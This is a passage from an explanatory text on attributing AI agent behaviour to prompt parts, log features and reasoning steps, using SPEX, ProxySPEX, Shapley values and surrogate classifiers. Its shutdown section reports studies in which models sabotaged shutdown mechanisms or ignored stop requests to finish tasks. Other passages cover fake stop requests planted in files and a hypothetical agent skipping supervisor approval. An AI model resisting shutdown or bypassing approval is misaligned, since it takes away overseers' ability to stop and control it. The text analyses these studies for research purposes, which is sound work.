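A prompt with 100 sentences contains about 79 million sets of up to five sentences, far too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for the few that matter. Instead of dividends, their method estimates Fourier coefficients, which describe the same value function in a different way:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

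For the refund agent's two active phrases, the Fourier coefficients are −0.15 for A, −0.25 for B and 0.1 for the pair. The analyst can then convert them into dividends (the pair's dividend is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4). Starting with Fourier coefficients helps because each one is an average over all coalitions, so noise in single runs has little effect on it.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups, and the results give only each group's sum. If few coefficients are large, many groups will contain just one large coefficient. To find out which set of features that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the masks with some features switched between present and absent. The group's sum changes sign exactly when the set contains an odd number of the switched features. SPEX chooses which features to switch using an error-correcting code from telecommunications, which requires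 far fewer batches of runs than switching one feature at a time. It then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other groups, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its group.

Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word credit "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX credits the pair. In another example, human annotators had marked three of the 128 sentences in a set of Wikipedia articles as necessary for answering a question, and SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of those three.

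Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake. They changed the trolley puzzle so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too well. That is plausible, but the interaction only shows that the four words together count against the correct answer. Rewriting the puzzle with a cart and a switch would be a simple test of their explanation.

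SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features, and it can fail if many interactions matter at once. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by also assuming that if three words have a large joint coefficient, pairs and single words among them usually have large coefficients too. To check this, they took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and dropped one feature at a time from each. On average, the smaller set was also among those with the largest coefficients more than 80 percent of the time. The check used DistilBERT and CLIP, two small models that are older than today's chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about current language models.

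ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits boosted trees to the results, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tests.

Trees suit the assumption because they are built one test at a time, each on the feature that most reduces the error. A tree can find a joint effect of A and B only after testing one of them. When both phrases are needed, testing A first still reduces the error, because A raises the refund probability by 0.4 on average over the masks. But suppose each phrase alone raises the probability to 0.9 and the two together cancel out, leaving 0.1. Then neither phrase has any effect on average, both get a Shapley value of 0, and testing either one first doesn't reduce the error. Butler and colleagues confirmed this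 weakness when the boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function made up of ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

On real inputs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Its surrogate was roughly 15 to 25 percent more faithful than LASSO, the one-score-per-feature regression that ContextCite uses. Removing the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those LASSO selected. The faithfulness comparison used masks that keep or drop each feature by coin toss, so it provides little evidence about small edits.

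Finding interactions still takes many runs. Butler and colleagues' budgets work out at about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences, while ContextCite used 32 runs for 98 sentences in one example. An analyst with a long document may therefore prefer to find the important sentences first with a method that needs few runs, then look for interactions only among those. With ten phrases, the analyst can skip the search, because testing all 1,024 combinations takes fewer runs than even the smallest of those budgets.

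### Thirty-two versions of one agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five components that developers often add to agents. Each component is a block of text in the prompt. One describes search tools, and the others tell the model to plan, to keep track of what it has found (memory), to reason in a fixed format, and to reflect after each step. In the main experiment, each of the 32 versions of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score, F1, measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

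The exact Shapley values were 0.177 for tools, 0.028 for reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Liu acknowledges that part of the tools score comes from the command for submitting an answer, which is also in that block.

The scores suggest removing planning and keeping reasoning, but removing planning from the complete agent raised F1 by only 0.003. Adding reasoning to tools alone lowered F1 by about 0.07, while adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised F1 by 0.094. Liu finds many such sign changes, although none of the twenty largest is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

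The largest interaction Liu reports involves tools, reasoning and reflection. The dividends follow from the published F1 scores:

| Components in the prompt | F1 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | |
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.237 |
| Reasoning | 0.099 | 0.052 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | −0.119 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.054 | −0.048 |
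| All three | 0.271 | 0.174 |

Liu calls the three-way dividend (0.175 before rounding) a synergy. The word is misleading because the three components together still do slightly worse than tools alone. The dividend is large because reasoning and reflection each lower performance when added to tools, and most of that loss disappears when both are present. The signs in the table match those for three copies of one instruction.

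The effect is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu describes it as exploratory. It comes from a single random seed, but Liu repeated the versions with tools on ten seeds. In the single run, combining reasoning and reflection with tools gave an F1 0.126 higher than adding the separate effects of reasoning and reflection would give, but this surplus is only 0.045 in the ten-seed averages.

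Liu also argues that the components mostly act separately, because a formula with one coefficient per component explains 91.6 percent of the variance across the 32 versions. But the presence or absence of tools alone explains about 86 percent, so the fit is weak evidence about how the other four components combine.

Adding reflection to tools lowered F1 by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter one. This reversal is not visible in reflection's Shapley values, which are 0.004 for the smaller model and, based on the published results, about −0.001 for the larger. For each model, gains in some combinations nearly cancel losses in others.

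With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, the extra components made almost no difference. It scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.369 and 0.372, and the smaller model scored 0.233 and 0.177. The smaller model's scores are averages over ten seeds, but the other two models' scores come from one seed each. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore test the components again rather than rely on scores from the old one.

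The results also depended on the task. On school maths problems, the small model was most accurate with tools, reasoning and reflection, scoring 0.43, compared with 0.24 with all five components. The published accuracies show that a developer could reach this best version by adding one component at a time, since adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and adding reasoning then raises it to 0.43. This contradicts Liu's claim that such a developer would get stuck at tools alone.

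### A clause that permits shutdown

Shutdown experiments give an example of a clause that acts together with the rest of an agent's prompt. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for the research group Palisade. The models had to solve a list of simple maths problems, fetching each with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

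*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the results for three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without a clause about shutdown, they resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A clause in the user's message telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Clarifying that the clause applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 percent, and adding that it took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2 percent.

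Schlatter and colleagues also found that models consistently obeyed the clause less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers generally train models to prioritize the system prompt.

Other rules show similar differences between models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares rules that use "must", "should" and "recommend". The strength of the verb made no difference to GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4, while Grok and DeepSeek often broke rules that were worded less strongly than a command.

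A Shapley value would greatly understate the shutdown clause's effect. Suppose a prompt can contain a task, a warning that shutdown will interrupt the task, and the clause, and that a model resists only if the task and the warning are both present. Let the resistance rate be 0.9 with those two parts and 0 once the clause is added, roughly as for GPT-5. The dividends are then 0.9 for the task and the warning together, and −0.9 for all three parts. The clause gets a score of −0.3, yet deleting it from the full prompt raises resistance by 0.9. If the rate with the clause were instead 0.72, as for Grok 4, the clause would score −0.06 and deleting it would raise resistance by 0.18. The scores are small because they average in prompts that lack the task or the warning, where there is no resistance for the clause to prevent.

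Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment and blamed ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model to complete maths problems and to comply with shutdown, without saying clearly which took priority. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model triggered the shutdown by immediately requesting the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7 percent of runs without a shutdown clause and in 84 percent with a clause similar to Palisade's. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the clause put shutdown above every other instruction and explained how to comply. Thorstad notes that models still complied in every run when the team also told them that a more capable system would replace them. The new wording also worked for o3 and o4-mini.

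BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's clause and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. A result of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so we can't tell which change mattered. DeepMind's clause likewise combined a statement of priority with an explanation of how to comply. Running each part without the other would separate their effects.

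Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a general drive to survive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to finish the task. They added that an instruction to prioritize shutdown had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They argued that one can always find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred or when it might return.

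The two groups therefore agree on more than their headlines suggest, but they still disagree about what it means when a model resists shutdown to finish a task. DeepMind's team sees a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and little evidence that models value their own survival. Others reply that AI risk theorists have long predicted this behaviour, since being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal. On that view, a strict clause outweighs the model's reason to resist but doesn't remove it.

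The effect of the clause can't show why a model resists shutdown. One model might resist because it misunderstands which instruction takes priority, and another because it understands but gives more weight to finishing the task. If a strict clause stops both, they could have the same resistance rate for every combination of prompt parts, and therefore the same scores and dividends. Other experiments can narrow down the explanation. When DeepMind's team asked three models to shut down after they had submitted their answers, all of them always complied, which counts against a strong survival drive in that setting. But in earlier Palisade tests with a weaker clause, resistance rose when the prompt warned models that they would never run again. DeepMind's threat of replacement did not raise resistance under the strict clause, so the effect of a threat may depend on the clause.

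Newer models resist stop requests less often, but the wording of the request still affects how often they comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions, using six wordings and ten positions, and tested how seven models responded. They also gave the models a way to check whether a request came from the authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3 percent of the time on each of the three sets of sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate ranged from 0.9 percent on one set to 11.7 percent on another. On recordings of real developers' work, its rate reached 18.2 percent for the simplest wording, a direct request to stop.

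No single wording produced the most resistance on all three sets, and the effect of position also varied. On one set, DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance rose from 1.6 percent for early requests to 6.1 percent for late ones. On another, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent, largely because it treated fewer late requests as suspicious.

Such suspicion can be justified. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. But on one set, Fable 5's non-compliance rate was 23 percent when it could not check a request, compared with 0 when it could. A refusal to stop may therefore come from caution about who is asking, from a tendency to finish the task, or from something else. On one set of sessions, 52 percent of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues warn that the stated reasons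 do not establish a model's motivation.

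## Surrogates fitted to logs of past agent runs

Rerunning an agent on altered prompts is sometimes too slow or simply impossible. A coding agent may work for hours on one task, and a service agent's past customers won't come back to repeat their conversations. But most agents leave logs, and an analyst can compute attribution scores from them without running the agent at all:

1. Describe every run with the same list of features, such as its number of steps, whether a keyword occurs in it, or whether a judge model (a language model that reads the log and answers fixed questions about it) found a certain fault.
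2. Record the decision or outcome of interest, such as whether the agent issued a refund.
3. Train a classifier to predict the outcome from the features.
4. Compute SHAP values on the classifier for each run, and average their sizes to rank the features.

The classifier is a surrogate, but its inputs differ from the agent's. The agent reads the phrases in its prompt, while the classifier uses descriptions such as "this run contained a planning fault", which someone added afterwards, usually by a rule of thumb. No edit to the prompt corresponds to removing such a description.

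The surrogate's attribution scores are easier to check when the features are settings that someone chose. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) predicts annotator agreement when language models grade student answers, using 33 features that include the model's family and size and the prompt's length and style. Anyone who doubts the attribution score for one of these settings can change the setting and grade the answers again.

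### Fifty airline runs

The airline study by Chaduvula and colleagues follows this design with 50 runs of an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each run, the judge, GPT-5, labeled each of six requirements as violated or not, using the agent's actions and the tools' results but not the official verdict on the task. A logistic regression then predicted success from the six labels.

Logistic regression adds up one contribution per label on the log-odds scale, so its SHAP values are simple. If $x_j$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, $\bar x_j$ is its average over the runs and $\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient, the score is

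$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j).$$

These are the results, with the violation counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Requirement | Violations in 31 successes | Violations in 19 failures | Success rate with violation | Success rate without | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Alignment | 13 | 12 | 52% | 72% | 0.473 |
| State Tracking Consistency | 6 | 10 | 38% | 74% | 0.422 |
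| Tool Correctness | 14 | 6 | 70% | 57% | 0.415 |
| Tool Choice Accuracy | 9 | 5 | 64% | 61% | 0.122 |
| Error Awareness & Recovery | 21 | 13 | 62% | 63% | 0.115 |
| Plan Adherence | 4 | 4 | 50% | 64% | 0.090 |

The ranking partly reflects how often the judge found each fault. If a share $p$ of the runs has a violation, the formula gives a mean absolute score of $2p(1-p)|\beta_j|$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The judge found Intent Alignment violations in exactly half of the runs and Plan Adherence violations in only eight. Working backwards, the coefficient for State Tracking Consistency is about 0.97, slightly larger than Intent Alignment's 0.95. Plan Adherence, in last place, has a larger coefficient than the two requirements above it. (This assumes that the baseline was the average of the same 50 runs.)

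Violations of Tool Correctness were associated with success, though incorrect tool calls are unlikely to help an agent succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the errors were minor and recoverable, or that the agents were attempting more complex tool use. Another possible explanation is that a run with more tool calls has more chances to include an incorrect one. Chance alone could explain the association, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the 13-point difference runs from about −14 to +40 points. A difference of that size would reach two standard errors only with around 200 runs, evenly split.

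The evidence on state tracking is stronger but still limited. If state tracking had no connection with success, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. If none of the six labels had any connection with success, there would still be roughly a 15 percent chance that at least one would show a result this unlikely. The regression also uses only 19 failures, about three per coefficient.

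Even the number of failures is uncertain. The published percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures (63.2 percent is 12 out of 19, for instance), but the paper's accuracy table gives 28 successes and 22 failures for the same benchmark. If three of the 14 successful runs with Tool Correctness violations were actually failures, the success rate would be 55 percent with a violation and 57 percent without one, and the puzzle would disappear.

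The paper also doesn't report the classifier's accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the six labels predict outcomes better than guessing success every time, which would be right for 62 percent of the runs.

Chaduvula and colleagues correctly call the attributions "correlative". They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". That figure comes from comparing a success rate of 38 percent in runs with inconsistent state tracking to 74 percent in runs without it, and the two groups may differ in many other ways, including task difficulty. On a second benchmark of web tasks, they call poor tool choice a "hard blocker" because neither of the two successful runs had that fault. But 18 of the 33 runs lacked it, so two runs picked at random would both lack it 29 percent of the time.

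### A keyword with a high score and no effect

Suppose the refund agent must get a supervisor's approval for every refund but sometimes skips this step. In half of its runs, the customer demands a refund that the returns policy forbids, so the agent can't both satisfy the customer and follow the policy. This conflict raises the probability of skipping approval from 10 to 60 percent, but the logs don't record the conflict.

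The analyst does have a keyword flag, which marks runs where the customer wrote "unacceptable". The word appears in 90 percent of the runs with a conflict and 10 percent of the others. The agent does not react to the word itself. In 1,000 runs, one would expect these numbers:

| Goal conflict | Keyword flag | Runs | Approval skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 270 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 30 |
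| No | Yes | 50 | 5 |
| No | No | 450 | 45 |

The agent skips approval in 275 of the 500 flagged runs (55 percent) and in 75 of the 500 unflagged ones (15 percent). A classifier whose only input is the flag will learn these two rates. The overall rate is 35 percent, so the flag's SHAP value is 0.55 − 0.35 = +0.20 in every flagged run and −0.20 in every other run.

These scores are exactly right for the classifier, and more logs would only make the estimate of the 40-point difference more precise. But deleting "unacceptable" from every message would change nothing, because the customers would still demand forbidden refunds.

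If the analyst also records the conflict, a good classifier will predict 60 percent with a conflict and 10 percent without one, whether or not the flag is present. For a run with both, the marginal rule then gives the conflict +0.25 and the flag 0. The conditional rule still gives the flag +0.10, because the flag remains a clue to the conflict. The analyst therefore needs the right feature as well as the right kind of score, and usually can't know which feature is missing.

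### Missing features in real logs

In real data on coding agents, task difficulty had the same role as the goal conflict. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents tried to fix the same 500 software bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. A surrogate trained on any one agent's logs would probably learn to associate long runs with failure.

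Harder tasks, however, take more steps and fail more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Comparing within a task removes differences in difficulty but brings in differences between agents, and stronger agents may do more checking. The number of steps could therefore get a negative or a positive score depending on what the analyst holds fixed, and neither score would show what happens if the same agent gets more steps.

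In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) described 9,191 coding runs by six systems using twelve features, including the number of steps. The other features, such as message length and the share of steps that contain an error, came from simple counts and pattern matching. They trained a tree ensemble to predict success from these features, none of which measured task difficulty. They computed TreeSHAP values only for runs held out of training, which prevents the scores from reflecting memorized cases but does not correct for missing features.

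Given a random successful run and a random failed one, their classifier ranks the successful run higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The keyword flag in the earlier example would reach 72 percent, even though it has no effect on the outcome. Predicting held-out runs well is therefore not evidence that a feature affects the outcome.

Banerjee and Raichura used the scores to measure how consistently an agent behaves. Each run's twelve SHAP values form a vector, and a system counts as consistent if its vectors point in similar directions, with an average similarity near 1. Three commercial systems scored between 0.77 and 0.83, and three agents built on Meta's open Llama models scored below 0.09. When Banerjee and Raichura used the standardized features instead of SHAP values, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the commercial ones no longer scored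 higher.

They take this as a sign that the attributions carry the behavioural signal, but the classifier could also have produced the gap. Suppose one feature, such as message length, distinguishes one system from the rest and contributes +1 to every run of that system. A second feature contributes +0.5 to one run and −0.5 to another. The attribution vectors for these two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but it would be −1 without the constant contribution. A classifier that partly identifies the system can therefore make that system's runs seem alike.

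Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge this possibility but did not run the tests that could rule it out. The gap persisted between repeated attempts at the same task, so a different mix of tasks can't fully explain it. But all the Llama agents ran inside the same agent software, which could explain the gap just as well as the models could.

Prediction can be much better when difficulty is held fixed. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (*Divergent Paths*, 2026) trained a separate predictor for each task, using a richer numerical representation of the agent's actions and observations. The best predictor ranked held-out successes above failures 95 percent of the time. Both the features and the grouping changed, so we can't tell from the comparison with 69 percent how much each contributed.

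### Errors in a judge's labels

A judge model may also label the runs wrongly, and its reliability depends heavily on the question. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two judges labelled 360 runs. They agreed in 93 to 97 percent of cases on questions such as whether a robot had never shared a piece of information or had shared it late. They agreed in 80 percent of cases on whether the reasoning was wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

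Judges can do well on a question that requires some interpretation. When asked whether a computer-using agent had noticed an earlier error, the judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) agreed with humans on 92.2 percent of 245 runs (kappa 0.77). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed strongly with humans on matters such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. State tracking in the airline study looks like one of these harder labels.

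People sometimes disagree about whether a response passes. In *TraceDance* (2026), a panel of judges matched human pass-or-fail verdicts 81.0 percent of the time, although failing every response would have matched 83.3 percent. The panel's kappa with the humans was 0.40, while the two humans' kappa with each other was 0.31. A surrogate fitted to such labels may give precise scores for a vaguely defined outcome.

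Random labelling errors usually make a score too small. For example, if we treat the keyword flag as a careless label for the goal conflict, the true 50-point difference shrinks to 40 and the score from 0.25 to 0.20.

The judge's errors are more dangerous when they depend on the outcome. A judge may be more likely to find fault with a run that seems to have gone badly. Suppose it marks a state-tracking fault in half of the failed runs and a fifth of the successful ones, regardless of how well the agent kept track. With 31 successes and 19 failures, the success rate would be about 39 percent with the label and 72 percent without it, which is almost exactly what the airline study found. Chaduvula and colleagues sensibly didn't tell the judge which runs had succeeded, but a judge can still see from a log that a booking went wrong.

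False information in a judge's prompt can change its score. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the environment confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database and scored the run 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning from an earlier screening, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

Small labelling errors can change the conclusions of an analysis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels for about 31 percent of the hypotheses with the largest models and about half with the smallest. Missed effects were the most common error. Someone who could choose among the models and a few prompt wordings could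 reverse the direction of 68 percent of the real effects.

More accurate models lowered the risk, so today's judges probably do better, but the task explained much more of the variation in risk than the model's accuracy did. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10 percent with 100 human labels alone, and 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. An analyst with 50 runs can label them all by hand in an afternoon or two, and this gives the surrogate better data than a judge model might.

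With thousands of runs, the analyst can check the judge on a sample or use a test from *BabelJudge* (2026). The test damages a correct log, for instance by altering a tool's result, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. It works better for faults that someone can insert into a log, such as a wrong argument in a tool call, than for faults like "poor planning".

### Features that follow from the decision

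Some features predict a decision because they result from it. Suppose the refund system sends a confirmation email after every refund and at no other time. A flag for that email would predict refunds perfectly and outrank every phrase in the prompt, even though blocking the email would not prevent any refunds.

Real logs contain less obvious cases. An agent that can't fix a bug may keep trying until it runs out of steps, so failure can make a run long and fill it with error messages. Banerjee and Raichura's classifier uses both features. One group they found in their data, which they call "drifting explorers", averaged 104 steps, with many errors and a success rate of 7 percent. A count over the whole run can't show whether the drifting made steps go wrong or was itself a result of the agent being stuck.

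The analyst can avoid the problem by using only features recorded before the decision. For a refund, that means cutting each log at the step before the agent issues it. A long task may have no single moment of decision, so an early cut-off is a compromise. For example, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at each agent's first ten steps and found that agents that edited code early succeeded less often. The final result can't have caused those edits, but a weak model may have caused both the early edits and the failure.

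### The gap between surrogate and target

The keyword classifier had the right success rates for its feature, but most surrogates have the separate problem of also fitting imperfectly. Researchers who build surrogates of slow simulations can study imperfect fit without worrying about missing features, because they choose the simulation's inputs.

In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) studied Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a grid move away if too many of their neighbours belong to another group. The model has five inputs, including population density and how intolerant people are. Saves and colleagues fitted 16 types of surrogate to 50 settings of these inputs and tested them on another 150.

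The surrogates gave conflicting explanations of the same simulation. For the final mixing of the population, a random forest attributed most of the importance to density, while a method that averages the nearest known cases spread it over most of the inputs. The importance rankings from all 16 surrogates fell into two broad groups. Saves and colleagues conclude that the explanations mostly describe the surrogates, not the simulation. They inferred this from the disagreement because computing SHAP values directly on the simulation would require far too many runs, and a single run can take half an hour.

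More encouragingly, they found that surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity on one measure. They recommend checking whether several accurate surrogates of different types give the same explanation. This can reveal a quirk of one type of surrogate, but not a fault in the data. In the keyword example, every accurate classifier would give the same value, +0.20.

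The size of the gap depends on the system as well as the surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, warns that simple surrogates can misrepresent strongly non-linear systems. Saves and colleagues fitted a surrogate to 300 simulated designs of a hybrid-electric aircraft, and it predicted the fuel needs of 700 others with an error of only 1.42 percent. An analyst has much better reason to trust scores from that surrogate than from one whose accuracy nobody has reported.

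A surrogate can also stay close to its target when it receives the same inputs. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recorded 1,000 games by each of several game-playing programs. They reduced each screen to 16 numbers and fitted simple models to predict the program's next move from them. They then measured each surrogate's fidelity to the original program and had the surrogate play the game itself. Decision trees generally did best and linear regression worst. The airline surrogate can't be tested this way because it is a classifier that takes six fault labels as input and can't book flights.

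Qian and colleagues' logs still lacked some of the variation a surrogate needs. One program made the same move throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so its SHAP values were close to zero for every feature. Prompt logs can have the same problem. If every logged run of the refund agent includes "keep customers happy", the surrogate can't give the phrase any credit, even though deleting it would more than halve the refund probability.

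### Choosing what to test

Even so, logs are a reasonable place to start. The analyst doesn't need to run the agent again, and the judge needs to read each log only once. Logs also contain requests from real customers, including kinds the analyst would not have thought to write. A ranking of features can summarize thousands of runs that nobody has time to read.

If the only decision is whether to stop a run, an accurate prediction is enough, even if it doesn't identify causes. Gill and colleagues used a predictor to stop training runs that were likely to give no useful signal, which cut training computation by up to 47.3 percent with about the same final performance.

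A manager who wants to change the agent's behaviour can use the scores to choose what to investigate. In the keyword example, an analyst who saw the +0.20 would read some flagged runs, where the forbidden demands are easy to notice. The analyst could then write pairs of requests that differ only in whether the policy allows the refund, and other pairs that differ only in the word "unacceptable". With 100 runs of each version, the first comparison should show a gap of about 50 points, give or take 6, and the second a gap near zero. This is a small version of the random ablations used on prompts, with fewer candidates to test because the analyst started from the logs.

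A similar experiment could test a pattern in the coding logs, where a later first edit had a correlation of 0.68 with success across the 19 agents. An analyst could run one agent on the same tasks with and without an instruction to read the code for several steps before editing. The effect may be modest for strong models. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two agent frameworks, one with a prompt of 350 characters and the other with 5,602 characters of detailed procedure. The second framework solved about 19 percentage points more tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 4 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The frameworks also differ in their tools, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

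The same data give a reason for caution about copying the habits of successful agents. Agents that spent more of their steps on testing generally succeeded more often (correlation 0.50), but one agent solved 78 percent of the tasks while spending 0.1 percent of its steps on testing.

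## Experiments on steps in the model's reasoning

When the manager deletes a phrase from the refund agent's prompt, it stays deleted. An analyst can also score the sentences in the agent's chain of thought, but if the analyst deletes one and lets the agent continue, the agent may write it again, because the prompt and the earlier reasoning that led to it are still there.

### A step that carries a phrase's effect

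Suppose phrase B ("you may refund small orders") now works only through one reasoning step, M: "This is a small order, so I may refund it." The agent always writes M if B is in the prompt and never writes it otherwise. It issues a refund with probability 0.9 if its reasoning contains M and 0.1 if not. After removing B, M or both, the analyst can let the agent continue reasoning or force it to answer at once:

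| Present | Refund probability if the agent may continue | Refund probability if it must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| M only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B and M | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of M | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the agent may continue reasoning after M is deleted, B leads it to write M again. Either one is then enough, so they share the credit as two copies of the same instruction would. If the agent must answer immediately, B alone has no effect and M gets all the credit. Both pairs of scores are correct for the same agent, because the value function includes the rule for what happens after a deletion.

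The "M only" row describes text that would never occur, since the agent doesn't write M without B. An analyst can exclude it by letting B and M join only in the order they appear in. *SPRM* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps, proves that a step's Shapley-style credit is then the change in value when the step joins the text before it. This is an asymmetric Shapley value with a single permitted order, and it gives B 0.8 and M 0. The manager would see the same 0.8 change after deleting B and running the agent from the start. M gets 0 because the agent was going to write M anyway once B was in the prompt, so the score doesn't show that the agent could manage without M.

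### Deleting steps and forcing answers

The simplest experiment changes a step and lets the model continue. Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, took school maths problems that GPT-4 had solved, changed one number in its reasoning by at most 3, and had the model rewrite everything after it. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 33 percent. GPT-4's figure was 65 percent on problems it could solve only by reasoning. These results don't prove that the numbers were useless to the model, because, as one reader suggested, it might have treated the wrong number as a typo and carried on with the one it expected.

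Keeping the later text fixed prevents such repairs. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence, leave the rest unchanged, and measure the probability the model still assigns to each later sentence. A single pass through the model covers all the later sentences, so a trace of 100 sentences takes about 100 passes and the model generates no new text. Their method, AttriCoT, then fits a linear surrogate. Because the default version deletes only one sentence at a time, the surrogate's coefficients are leave-one-out scores unless the analyst adds a penalty.

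In tests on four open models, AttriCoT's rankings predicted the effects of removing text better than an earlier masking method did, by up to 15 to 30 percent on school maths problems. They beat the models' own rankings by much more. The test may favour AttriCoT somewhat, because both remove text while keeping the rest fixed.

Keeping the later text fixed can also hide a step's influence. If the agent follows M with "So a refund is allowed here", deleting M leaves a sentence that carries the same information, and M gets a low score. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this objection and warn that a model may repair its reasoning when it continues. They instead briefly train the model to be less likely to write a given step at that point, then measure the change in its confidence in its current answer. Accuracy on unrelated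 questions was similar whether they suppressed high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the scores. But every step needs its own training run, and each score compares two slightly different models.

Forcing the model to answer early avoids both repairs and leftover text. The experimenter cuts the reasoning after a sentence, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this test. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses it to find when an answer forms. After each sentence, the model may have no confident answer, a confident answer that it later abandons, or its final answer. The study includes only problems where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

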